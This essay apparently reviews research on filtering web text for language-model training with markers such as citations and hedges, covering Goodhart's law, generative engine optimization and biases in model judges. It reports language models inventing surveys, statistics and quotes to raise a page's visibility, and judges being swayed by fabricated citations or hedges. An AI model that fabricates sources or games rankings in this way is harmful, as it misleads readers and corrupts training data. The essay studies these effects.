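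So this model shows only a mild form of Goodhart's law, in which the marker becomes less informative but never does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that harm depends on the tails of the noise, meaning how often very large errors occur. With normal noise and a normal goal, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the selected items goes to zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. With exponential noise, which produces large errors more often, and a goal that has a maximum, tightening the threshold eventually raises the measure without improving the goal, which they call weak Goodhart.

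The worst results come from noise that follows a power law, where enormous errors are rare but not negligible. If this noise has a thicker tail than the goal, the correlation among the top items turns negative, so higher-scoring ones tend to be worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong Goodhart. If the goal has the thicker tail, selection stays useful, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls "benign".

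Nobody seems to have measured these tails for markers on web pages, but there is some reason to worry about citations. Most pages have few or none, while an automatically generated bibliography can have thousands, and no essay is a thousand times more carefully reasoned than the average one. The very highest citation counts would therefore come almost entirely from noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a worse case, in which the size of the errors depends on the goal. If careful essays always have between five and thirty citations, and link farms have either none or ten thousand, a strict enough threshold keeps only link farms.

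El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rough rule for thick-tailed noise. If the measure and the goal have correlation ρ across all items, keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the filter should keep at least the top 49%. A filter as strict as FineWeb-Edu's, which kept a little under 9% of the text, would need a correlation of about 0.996. Any web filter is unlikely to achieve this, yet the models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on exams. The errors in educational scores may have tails too thin for the rule to apply, or the harm may not show up in exam scores.

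### Gao's filtering experiment

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021), an early experiment with real text, found that stricter filtering made models worse past a certain point. Leo Gao of EleutherAI, an open research group, imitated the filter OpenAI had used on GPT-3's training data. That filter used a shallow classifier trained to distinguish ordinary Common Crawl pages from pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI treated resemblance to the linked pages as a sign of quality and discarded about 98.7% of the crawl.

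Gao had no access to OpenAI's data, so he trained a similar classifier on OpenWebText2, an open substitute for the Reddit collection. He built six training sets with increasingly strict filters, which discarded between 41% and 93% of the documents. The filters randomly let a few low-scoring pages through. Each training set came to 40 GB because Gao put more raw text through the stricter filters. He trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on each set and tested it on 13 tasks.

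Average accuracy rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. Every model had the same amount of text, so a shortage can't explain the fall. On several tasks, the results were too noisy or too close to guessing to show a trend. On most of the others, accuracy also rose and then fell, although the turning point varied, and the strictest filter gave the best result on almost none of them.

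To see what the strict filters had removed, Gao then trained another classifier to tell book text from pages like those in the Reddit collection, and used it to estimate how much of each training set resembled books. He reasoned that if the quality filter favoured good writing, the book-like share should grow as the filter became stricter, because junk looks nothing like a book. The share stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling the abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, began to disappear even earlier. Both kinds of text became scarce before accuracy fell on the related task, which for books was predicting the last word of a passage from a novel.

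Gao conjectured that Goodhart's law, specifically its regressional form, explains the fall. The bell-curve model above makes the regressional part doubtful, because in that model a stricter threshold never lowers average virtue. Something outside that model must be causing the fall, such as noise with thick tails. The missing books and abstracts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that a strict filter removes whole kinds of good text. A novel or a medical abstract can be excellent without looking like a page that is popular on Reddit. A model that scores each page separately can't represent this loss, because the value of a corpus depends partly on its variety. A filter for citations could do similar damage by favouring academic papers over repair manuals.

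Gao tested only one shallow classifier, much cruder than the ones developers use now, and he did not expect his turning points to apply to other classifiers, tasks or datasets. His error bars reflect the limited number of test questions but not the variation between training runs.

### Removing bad text or finding good text

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025), a later study with better classifiers, found a different pattern. The researchers trained classifiers to tell ordinary web text from five small reference collections, including a mathematics corpus and OpenOrca, a set of instruction-following examples. They then trained 350-million-parameter models on the top-scoring slice of the web text. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions, generally rose as the slice became smaller. It dipped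 under the strictest filtering only with the mathematics classifier.

As selection became stricter, the same models at first got better at predicting text from four of the five reference collections, then got worse. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-heavy web text, the strictest filters led to worse predictions than no filter. The selected pages had become less like the reference text the classifier was supposed to recognize. This looks like Goodhart's law applied to that resemblance, even though the exam results improved.

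Nait Saada and colleagues attribute this to how such a classifier ranks pages. Its score depends on the ratio of a page's likelihood in the reference collection to its likelihood in ordinary web text, so a page can score highly because it is very unlike the web, without being typical of the reference collection. To check this, they divided KnowledgePile itself into ten groups by score. Stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the top group but badly damaged prediction of the bottom group, which looked more like ordinary web text. They conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad text and recommend against using one to select a tiny "golden" subset.

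They also found a classifier relying on a surface feature, document length. OpenOrca's documents were shorter than the web pages, so the classifier gave higher scores to short pages. Changing the selection of OpenOrca documents did not remove the bias until they also chose shorter web pages for the comparison.

This suggests that a developer could use a marker to remove the pages with the worst scores, but should treat the remaining pages alike rather than rank them. The strongest support comes from another experiment by Nait Saada and colleagues. They divided web text into slices by score, trained a model on each slice, and tested every model on every slice. If the scores formed a true quality ranking, the models trained on higher slices should also have done well on lower ones. That is roughly what happened when the team created the quality differences artificially, by shuffling the words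 in a growing share of documents. With the classifier's scores, models trained on average-scoring slices did better than those trained on the bottom 30% or the top 5%. They even predicted the top pages better than a model trained on those pages, possibly because average pages are more varied.

Other evidence favours ranking, including the accuracy results in the same study. *Gaperon* compared four English datasets by training a model of 1.5 billion parameters on each. FineWeb-Edu and the top 10% of pages by score gave better results than the unfiltered text and a looser selection. The Allen Institute for AI combined the two approaches for its open model *Olmo 3* (2025), dropping the lowest-scoring 40% of the text on each topic and repeating the highest-scoring text up to seven times.

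The best threshold may also depend on the size of the training run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sorted text into twenty quality tiers and found that the smallest runs did best on the top three tiers and the largest on the top six. Part of the reason may be that a long run on only three tiers has to repeat the same text many times.

Mohri and colleagues went further and asked whether a large enough training run needs a filter at all. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it, the strictest keeping 2.1%. With little computing power, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. But once a model had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered versions. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually improved the larger models. The researchers estimate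 that the full crawl would overtake one standard filter at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for current frontier training runs. For now, a floor probably still saves a lot of computing time.

To serve as a low floor, a marker must appear on nearly all sound pages and be missing from many unsound ones. Suppose the developer filters the invented pages by accepting any that give at least one reason, number or source, instead of requiring a citation. If 95% of the sound pages and 60% of the unsound ones pass, the filter keeps 285 sound pages and 420 unsound ones. The sound share falls from 56% under the citation filter to 40%, but the developer loses 15 sound pages instead of 120.

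A floor of this kind works only if nearly every sound page passes it. Hedges and stock steelman phrases don't qualify, because a page can explain correctly why concrete cracks without using either. Citations might qualify in a narrow field such as medical research, but are unlikely to across the whole web. A floor does protect against extremal Goodhart, because a page with three hundred citations gets no more credit than a page with three.

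A low floor on markers offers less protection against falsehood. It would mostly remove pages with no visible argument, such as menus and gibberish, while a well-written false page with three citations would pass. Mohri and colleagues argue that a large model can cope with junk because junk looks different from good text. They expect harm from false statements that look the same as true ones, such as many pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France. Such pages may be rare, since a brief search of the crawl on four exam subjects found at least ten times as many documents supporting the correct answers as contradicting them.

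## Imitation by web publishers and by generated text

In the example of 1,000 invented pages, a citation filter became useless once citations were as common on unsound pages as on sound ones. That could happen because publishers add citations when they benefit from doing so, or because language models include them in generated text without being prompted to. Both are forms of imitation, in which markers appear in a text without the virtue they are meant to signal.

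The argument about publishers assumes that they can learn which features a system rewards, that they gain from having those features, and that a marker takes less effort to produce than the virtue it signals. If any of these assumptions is false, publishers have little reason to fake the markers.

For a training corpus, the first two premises look false. Developers don't tell publishers which pages passed a filter. Passing also brings publishers no visitors or money, and some would rather stay out of training corpora.

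This objection defeats the simplest version of the argument, in which publishers write for the training filter. But anyone can see which pages search engines rank highly and which pages answer engines such as Perplexity cite in their prose replies. If these engines favour pages with references and statistics, publishers may add them to be ranked or cited, and a crawler will later collect those pages. Generated text can have the same features whatever the publisher's motives.

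### When a writer adds a reference

Researchers who study strategic classification ask how people change their behaviour when a scoring rule decides something they care about. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use the field's standard model. A person with features *x* faces a scoring rule *f* and chooses the change *a* that gives the largest value of:

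> *f*(*x* + *a*) − *c*(*a*; *x*)

Here *c* is the cost of making the change. A writer in this model adds a marker when the expected gain exceeds its cost.

Suppose a high place in the search results is worth £100 to a builder whose page explains why concrete steps crack. If he expects a reference to raise his chance of getting it from 20% to 30%, the reference is worth £10. Finding a study of frost damage, reading it and correcting the page takes an afternoon and costs him £60. Asking a chatbot to invent a plausible reference costs 20p. An unscrupulous builder will use the invented reference, and an honest one will add nothing.

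Suppose the search engine starts to check that references exist. The invented reference is now worth nothing, but the genuine one still costs £60 and brings in £10. The unscrupulous builder can instead link to a real paper on pigments for 50p. The check removes one kind of cheating, but it doesn't make anybody read about frost. To get better pages, the engine would have to make honest work the cheapest way to succeed, and make success worth more than the work costs.

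Miller and colleagues call a response "gaming" if it changes the score but not the underlying quality, and "improvement" if it raises the quality too. They measure improvement as average quality after people respond to the rule minus average quality before. Which one a rule produces depends partly on whether the behavior it rewards causes quality or results from it. In their example, a software company prefers job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. This rule produces better engineers if contributing builds skill, but not if skilled people are just more likely to contribute.

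Adding references may or may not make a text more accurate. A writer who has already checked everything gains no accuracy from three more footnotes, but one who has to find a source for "expands by about nine per cent" might discover that the figure was wrong.

A filter that counts only a marker can therefore still improve what people write. Miller and colleagues prove this with a small model, which translates easily to references. Suppose that checking makes a page sounder, that sounder pages tend to have more references, and that the filter counts only the references. The writer chooses an amount of extra checking, *a*, and of extra references, *b*, at a cost of:

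> ½ (*c*₁₁*a*² + 2*c*₁₂*ab* + *c*₂₂*b*²)

The constants are scaled so that *c*₁₁*c*₂₂ − *c*₁₂² = 1. The writer's best response is to add *c*₁₁ references and change the amount of checking by −*c*₁₂, so average soundness also changes by −*c*₁₂.

The filter's effect on the page depends on the sign of *c*₁₂, which describes how doing one activity changes the effort the other takes. It is negative for a writer who collects references while reading, because doing both together takes less effort than doing them separately. With *c*₁₁ = 1, *c*₂₂ = 1.25 and *c*₁₂ = −0.5, this writer adds one unit of references and half a unit of checking, and the page gets better. If a chatbot supplies the references, *c*₁₂ is roughly zero and the response is pure gaming. If *c*₁₂ is 0.5, because formatting references takes time the writer would have spent checking, the filter makes the page worse.

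A developer can't determine this constant from a page. Miller and colleagues also prove that designing rules that reliably produce improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause quality and which only accompany it.

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, analyse what a decision-maker gains from knowing which features cause an outcome. In their loan example, income affects whether someone can repay, while education may only be correlated with repayment. Counting education encourages applicants to spend effort on something that won't help them repay, whereas counting only income can turn rejected applicants into reliable borrowers. Under the assumptions of one theorem, the best rule based only on causes makes no errors once people have adapted. The rule has to be overly demanding at first,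 and people have to be willing to make a large enough effort. Góis and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data.

This advice is hard to apply to a corpus filter, because the causes of a sound page include reading, measuring and checking, which all happen before the text reaches the filter.

### Copying whatever ranks first

Publishers can respond to a ranking rule without knowing what it is. *Driving the Herd* (Goren and Tennenholtz, 2021) tested this with 100 students on an information retrieval course in 240 competitions, each lasting five rounds and based on one search query, such as "barbados". In each competition, two students edited texts of up to 150 words and earned bonus marks for high rankings. After every round they saw all the competing texts and their ranks, but not the ranking rule. The researchers filled the remaining places with texts from an earlier competition,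 which the students thought were written by live opponents.

In 150 of the competitions, the researchers also planted a text of their own in first place, whatever score the ranking rule would have given it. The students copied its features:

- Some planted texts were very short, averaging 30 words, while the example texts given to students at the start averaged 133. The students' texts shrank sharply for four rounds, then grew slightly in the fifth.
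- Others avoided the words of the query, for instance by calling Barbados "Bimshire". The students removed query words from their own texts, although they knew that nearly every ranking method rewards them. They put some back in the last round or two.
- Others contained the query words but didn't answer the question behind them. One discussed two pirates instead of the history of Barbados. Human annotators found that the students' texts became much less relevant too.

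The actual ranking rule rewarded query words and did not particularly favor short texts. The students had inferred a false rule from one prominent example, and seem to have partly abandoned it when it didn't work. A publisher could make the same mistake with footnotes, adding them because the top result for a query happens to have twenty, even if they don't affect the ranking.

In another 60 competitions, the researchers planted no text and instead changed the ranking rule to favour texts whose vocabulary resembled documents on one aspect of the topic, such as the Barbadian flag. The students' vocabulary moved significantly more towards the favoured aspect than towards an alternative one. But when annotators judged whether the texts were relevant to each aspect, the difference was not statistically significant. This is the experiment's closest parallel to the worry about epistemic filters,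 because a rule that scored wording changed the wording more clearly than it changed the texts' judged relevance.

In *Competitive Retrieval*, Nachimovsky and Raiber (2024) again found that students copied highly ranked texts when competing on several related queries at once. The copying was weaker when the students could use generative AI tools. Students also found it much harder to rank well on all the queries when a neural network did the ranking, because its rankings varied more from query to query.

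The same paper proves that such contests need not reach a stable outcome. Suppose two publishers compete on three queries, and a page's score for each query rises with the space given to that query up to some peak, then falls. If the peak is at more than half the page, there is no stable outcome. If it is at exactly half, a stable outcome exists, but two publishers who keep making their best reply to each other can cycle through the same pages without reaching it.

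These competitions support the first premise, at least where feedback is quick and rivals are few. Each student faced four other texts and saw the effect of each edit in the next round. A real publisher competes with thousands of pages, on many queries, under a ranking rule that changes. None of the competitions tested hedges, citations or steelman formulas.

### What added sources and statistics gain

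The second premise, that publishers benefit from adding markers, has been a popular claim since *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on answer engines. "Generative engine optimization", or GEO, means editing a page so that answer engines make more use of it. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues took user questions and the top five Google results for each. They gave all five pages to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and had it write an answer with citations. Then they had a language model edit one of the five pages, chosen at random, and compared the answers from before and after the edit.

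The main measure was the page's share of the words in the answer, with less weight given to later sentences. The average share was 19.3% without edits, 24.6% with added sources, 25.2% with added statistics and 27.2% with added quotations. The last figure is a relative gain of 41% and is the source of the often repeated claim that these edits raise visibility by "up to 40%".

Rewriting the page in more fluent prose also raised its share, to 24.7%, as much as adding sources did. With an authoritative tone the share was only 21.3%, and stuffing the page with keywords reduced it to 17.7%.

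Some of the edits show that a marker can raise a page's visibility with little substance behind it. For a question about Swiss chocolate, the editing model attributed a sentence about how much chocolate the Swiss eat to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility rose by 132.4%. On a page about robots and jobs, the model inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement", and visibility rose by 65.5%. Aggarwal and colleagues present these as examples of gains without substantial new information. Martinez (2026) points out in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* that the experiment had no strong check that added statistics and references were true.

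Later tests found much smaller benefits. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested the same kinds of edit using about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. They measured how many places each edit moved a page up or down in the order of an answer engine's citations. The table compares the two experiments. Its last three columns give the average change with GPT-4o-mini as the engine, and a positive number means an earlier citation.

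| Change to the page | Share of the answer in 2023 | Web questions | News | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 19.3% | – | – | – |
| Added sources | 24.6% | +0.03 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Added statistics | 25.2% | −0.53 | −0.05 | −0.80 |
| Added quotations | 27.2% | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| More fluent prose | 24.7% | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.32 |
| First place in the engine's input | Not tested | +0.87 | +0.70 | +1.54 |

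Added sources made almost no difference, and added statistics tended to push a page down. Only 3 of 54 combinations of editing method and subject area produced a statistically significant gain. The six subject areas included three kinds of product recommendation. None of the three gains involved answering questions, and none came from adding sources, statistics or quotations alone. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the engine, no edit helped significantly. Placing an unedited page first in the engine's input was far more effective than any rewriting. Both engines were small models from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently.

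The two experiments don't strictly contradict each other, because a page can take up more of an answer without being cited any earlier. But both start from pages the engine has already received. A test by Kim and colleagues, described in Martinez's July 2026 survey of 45 studies, included the earlier step of finding pages among 171,003 documents. Rewriting the body of a page reduced its appearances in the top 20 by about 9% and its final citations by 6%. Martinez concludes that generic recipes transfer poorly between settings, and that the most dependable advantages are relevance to the question and position in the engine's input. In an experiment by Wan and colleagues on disputed questions, also cited in the survey, models often gave more weight to a close match with the question than to scientific references or a neutral tone.

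The benefit shrinks further when competing pages make the same edits. When Aggarwal and colleagues added sources to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility and the one ranked first lost 30.3%. Puerto and colleagues applied their two most effective edits to between one and ten of the competing pages. The average gain per page fell steadily as more pages were edited and approached zero when all of them were.

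The second premise is therefore weak for the markers that matter here. An engine may reward an added source in some conditions, but a publisher can't count on it. Publishers may still imitate these markers, because they act on what they believe will work. The students who removed query words acted on a mistaken belief, and Martinez notes that people often repeat the 40% figure as a general promise about ranking highly in ChatGPT.

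Publishers may also keep the markers after the benefit disappears. Suppose ten publishers all add references and end up in the same positions as before. Each may keep its references for fear of losing its place. A crawler then collects ten pages with references, and a filter that counts references can no longer distinguish between them.

### The cost of a plausible statistic

A language model makes the third premise easy to satisfy for any marker that nobody checks. Liu and Xu (2026), in *Think Before Writing*, describe a system that writes advertising pages from scratch to attract citations. It represents a page by 13 adjustable features, including levels for statistics, cited sources, quotations and authoritative tone. A search procedure has GPT-4o-mini write a page for each combination of settings it tries, places the page beside five real ones and keeps the settings that work best.

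The writing prompt asks for "impressive statistics" and "authentic-sounding quotes" about the brand. Another prompt asks a language model to suggest a realistic product or brand name, so there may be no real product to describe or customer to quote. In the model of the builder's choice, genuine statistics and quotes would then be unavailable, not just harder to produce.

Visibility rose from 13.34% for an unoptimized advertising page to 18.31% for the optimized page when GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, from 8.89% to 15.35% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 5.20% to 10.17% with Qwen-plus. To see which features mattered, Liu and Xu held each one at its minimum and optimized the rest. Visibility fell most when they minimized statistics or cited sources. This partly restores support for the second premise, since markers may raise visibility when a model builds the whole page around them, even if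 adding them to a finished page does little.

How much a marker contributes still depends on the rest of the page. In an education example, the settings with the highest visibility specified more quotations and a more authoritative tone, but fewer statistics and cited sources, than the settings with the highest quality score. A language model produced the quality score by rating qualities such as fluency, usefulness and credibility, and it would not necessarily detect an invented statistic.

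The search runs for eight generations with eight candidates in each and tests every candidate five times, which comes to roughly 320 tests per topic. None of these tests checks whether anything on the page is true. Once the system has found good settings, generating another page takes one call to a small model.

Liu and Xu also tested simple edits on finished pages. On pages written by people, adding sources raised average visibility by 1.11 percentage points, and adding statistics raised it by 2.33. On the generated advertising pages, the same edits lowered it by 1.56 and 1.13 points, respectively. Liu and Xu suggest that the generated pages were already fluent, so more editing made them repetitive and less natural. This experiment, like the others, assumes that the engine has already found the page.

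### Generated text without a motive

Most people who generate text for a website probably aren't trying to score well on anything. They ask for an article about concrete steps, and the model writes it in its usual style, which can include markers nobody requested, as Bakhshi's count of performed markers suggests. These markers can therefore spread without any publisher learning a rule or deciding whether the markers are worth adding.

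Generated citations are also an imperfect sign of support. Martinez reports a 2023 audit by Nelson Liu and colleagues of four answer engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. They found that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to, close to the rate Jergas and Baethge found in medical journals. Only 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations. Martinez also covers a 2026 audit in which Xu and colleagues judged about 11% of 98,020 individual claims to have insufficient support. The audits used different units, so the figures don't show how much answer engines have improved.

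How much this matters for a corpus depends on how much of the web is generated. In an audit again reported by Martinez, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) collected pages that commercial answer engines had cited. An automatic detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 pages as AI-generated. The analysis excluded 27.1% of the cited addresses because the pages were inaccessible, removed or not text.

The generated share of pages cited by answer engines can differ from the generated share of new web pages, because answer engines choose what to cite. They may avoid the poorest generated sites or, if the optimizers succeed, prefer generated ones. The cited pages also vary in age.

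The detector's errors could change the figure a good deal. If it recognizes a share *s* of generated pages and wrongly flags a share *e* of human ones, the true generated share is:

> true share = (flagged share − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

The next table applies this to the 16%, using invented error rates.

| Generated pages recognized | Human pages wrongly flagged | True generated share |
|---|---|---|
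| 90% | 1% | 17% |
| 90% | 5% | 13% |
| 90% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 31% |

A detector that mistakes careful human prose for generated text would be especially misleading here, because it would overestimate how much generated text there is among the pages an epistemic filter is meant to find.

### From one corpus to the next

Generated text could also make the problem self-reinforcing. A filter selects pages with many markers, a model trained on them learns to write that way, people publish what the model writes, and the next crawl collects it. The filter then selects those pages, perhaps more readily than pages written by people.

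Researchers have measured parts of this loop separately. The experiment by Tice and colleagues covers the step from corpus to model, but only for stories about AI. Bakhshi counted markers in model essays without tracing them to the training data. The markers could have come from ordinary web text or from later training in which people or other models rate a chatbot's answers. The 16% figure suggests that many generated pages reach the web. The nearest evidence for the last step is Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's finding that rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style tends to raise its educational score. Nobody appears to have followed one marker through the whole loop, and retraining the classifier on newly labelled pages would complicate it further.

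The invented pages show how the loop might work if every step occurred. The crawl again starts with the original 1,000 pages, 300 of them sound, and the filter keeps only pages with a citation. A model is then trained on the kept pages. Because all of them have a citation, the model in this example puts one on every page it writes. In each round, its pages replace a random 16% of the crawl and are sound exactly as often as the pages they replace.

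| Rounds completed | Pages with a citation | Sound share of the kept pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 56% |
| 1 | 429 | 46% |
| 2 | 520 | 41% |
| 5 | 716 | 35% |
| 10 | 881 | 32% |

The share of sound pages in the crawl stays at 30%, but the filter loses its ability to find them. The filter also concentrates generated text. After one round, the model has written 16% of the crawl but 37% of the pages the filter keeps, because all the model's pages pass and most human-written pages don't.

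The real process would probably be slower, because new pages mostly add to old ones instead of replacing them, and corpora such as FineWeb include snapshots from many years. A developer could interrupt the loop by relying on snapshots from before language models became common, but would miss everything published since.

The example also assumes that the model cites sources regardless of whether its reasoning is sound. If it cited sources on 60% of its sound pages and 20% of its unsound ones, as the human writers do, the sound share of the kept pages would stay at 56% no matter how much of the web it wrote. None of the audits above measured whether models cite sources more often when their reasoning is sound.

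## How scoring models come to rely on markers

The filter in the 1,000-page example counted citations because its developer designed it to. A real scoring classifier learns from examples, so it can come to rely on markers without anyone intending it, even if no publisher imitates them. The annotator model may score pages higher or lower for their markers, and the scoring classifier learns to reproduce those scores from whatever features it can detect. Later rounds of labelling and retraining may then cause classifier drift, an increase in the classifier's reliance on markers relative to substance.

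Most evidence on annotator models comes from tests of model judges, which are language models that developers prompt to grade other models' answers. None of these tests had a judge score web pages for a training corpus.

### Hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether a hedge changes a judge's verdict. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. People had already marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o then produced two more versions of each answer, one with a confident phrase such as "very confidently" and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure". Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version, and judged whether the answer was correct. The added phrase changed neither the answer nor the reference, so the verdict should have stayed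 the same.

The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's answers as correct.

| Judge | Right, no hedge | Right, hedged | Wrong, no hedge | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

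Llama-3-8B accepted wrong answers without a hedge more often than right answers with one. Hedges also raised its accuracy on wrong answers, but only because they made it reject more answers, right or wrong. GPT-4-turbo moved slightly in the other direction. Confident phrases had much smaller effects, lowering acceptance of GPT-4's right answers by at most 4.9 points.

Hedges barely affected human judges' accuracy. Nine people marked 100 of the items, with three people for each version, and were right 87.3% of the time without hedges and 87.0% with them. Their sample mixed right and wrong answers, so errors in opposite directions could partly cancel out. That can't explain the contrast with the models, because Llama-3-8B's accuracy on all of GPT-4's answers, right and wrong together, fell from about 87% to 54%.

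Llama-3-70B looks fairly robust in this test, which is encouraging because it also labelled FineWeb-Edu's sample. But in this test it had a reference answer. In the second part of EMBER, judges had no reference answer and had to pick the correct one of two responses to an instruction. Llama-3-70B chose correctly 88.5% of the time when neither response had a hedge, and 72.0% when only the correct one did.

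The researchers also had Llama-3-70B compare ordinary responses from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to them. An annotator model scoring a web page has no reference answer either, so these results probably better indicate how it would behave.

All five judges date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures don't show how a current model would respond. The figures still matter for corpora that Llama-3-70B has already labelled.

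### When the rubric asks for hedges

Most of these judges marked hedged answers down, whereas an epistemic filter would be more likely to mark them up. A simple model of an annotator's score shows why the two problems are related:

> score = *a* × substance + *b* × hedges

When the prompt covered only correctness, *b* was negative for most of the judges. A rubric point for acknowledging uncertainty would raise *b*, perhaps enough to make it positive. The annotator would then give hedged pages higher scores instead of lower ones, but its scores would still depend on the wording.

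The two effects might also cancel out and leave *b* near zero. That would be ideal for judging correctness, but not for judging epistemic virtue. A hedge should raise the score of a page about a doubtful claim and lower the score of one saying that smoking "may be linked" to lung cancer, and no single value of *b* can do both. EMBER did not test whether a model can tell such cases apart, because its judges assessed only whether answers were correct.

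Rewording the instructions may help somewhat. The researchers tried several prompting methods, and some made the judges more robust, but hedges still affected the verdicts.

### Real and invented citations

Citations have less consistent effects than hedges. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) presented language models with claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, pairs true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, with about 55,000 prompts for each of the four combinations. They also tested the claims without citations.

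The researchers evaluated seven models, using the full set of prompts for three small models and a balanced subset of 15,000 prompts for the other four. A separate model, Qwen3-8B, was told whether each claim was true and judged whether the response contained a factual error. The table shows the effect of adding a fabricated citation.

| Model | Change in error rate on true claims | Errors on false claims |
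|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 points | Fewer |
| GPT 5.4 mini | +19.6 points | Fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 points | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 points | More |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 points | More |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 points | More |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 points | No clear change |

The three models whose errors on true claims rose most made 6.5 to 13.9 points fewer errors on false ones. If an error usually means rejecting a true claim or accepting a false one, the citation made these models more likely to reject any claim, much as hedges did to Llama-3-8B. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 made more errors on both kinds of claim, so a general tendency to reject claims can't explain their results. Khurana and colleagues conclude that a citation can prompt scrutiny in some model families and act as an endorsement in others.

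Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points. But many of these "real" citations were unrelated to the claim. The general-knowledge claims come from a Wikipedia-based dataset with no academic references, so the researchers filled in authors, journals and years from the science, law and medicine citations. A true statement about a film might have been attributed to a medical paper, which would be a good reason to doubt it. Fabricated citations also did the most damage on general-knowledge claims, with error rates on true claims of about 78% for Llama and 77% for Claude.

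The form of a citation mattered more than the standing of its source. An invented paper in an obscure journal had about the same effect as one in an elite journal. The position and wording of the citation changed error rates by 4 to 17 points, and opening with "According to [source]" was one of the two most harmful formats in five models. But the models responded to relevance in law, where DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7.0% of legal claims with legal citations and 35.7% of those with citations from other fields.

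Khurana and colleagues tested how models respond to claims, which is different from scoring a text. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a task closer to an annotator's. In one part of the study, judges chose the better answer in each of 150 pairs, then chose again after the researchers had a model add a fake citation to one of the two answers.

Judges sometimes choose differently even when the answers are unchanged, so the fake citation's effect should be compared with how often they repeat a choice under identical conditions. ChatGPT repeated 90.6% of its choices under identical conditions and 66.2% after the fake citation. GPT-4o fell from 92.5% to 78.7%, Claude 3.5 from 91.5% to 86.5%, and GPT-4-Turbo only from 85.6% to 84.6%. These comparisons are rough because the rates under identical conditions come from a dataset of 439 pairs and may not cover the same 150.

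Fake web addresses affected the judges less than fake books or quotations did. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because models are used to seeing web references, or because a link is too short to have much influence. Links are the usual form of citation on the web, so an annotator might react less strongly to ordinary pages than these figures suggest. AuthorityBench can't show whether this is true, because none of its prompt templates included hyperlinks.

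### Style, errors and stated reasons

A judge's sensitivity to markers matters most relative to its sensitivity to substance. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared the two on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a model judge compares answers with those of a baseline model. They altered all of one model's answers in the same way, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and measured how far the model's score fell.

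| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone throughout | 96% |

The judge's instructions listed correctness first and said that short answers typically score higher on it. Still, the result is less damning than it looks, because a factual change affected one statement in a long answer, while sarcasm affected the whole text. Compression also removed explanations a reader might have wanted. One altered answer about building a chatbot recommended inconsistent formatting for the chatbot's data but left a page of other advice unchanged, so a modest penalty was reasonable.

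Feuer and colleagues also had judges rate five qualities separately before giving an overall verdict. Across the models they compared, the average correlation with the overall scores was 0.999 for style and 0.881 for correctness. But the judges gave all these ratings in a single reply, so an overall preference could have influenced the style ratings as easily as the reverse.

FineWeb-Edu's annotator wrote a short justification before each score. The evidence is mixed on whether a developer could detect reliance on markers by reading these justifications. Ye and colleagues describe judges openly favouring answers because they contained citations, even fake ones. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), the justifications did not disclose the judges' reliance on markers.

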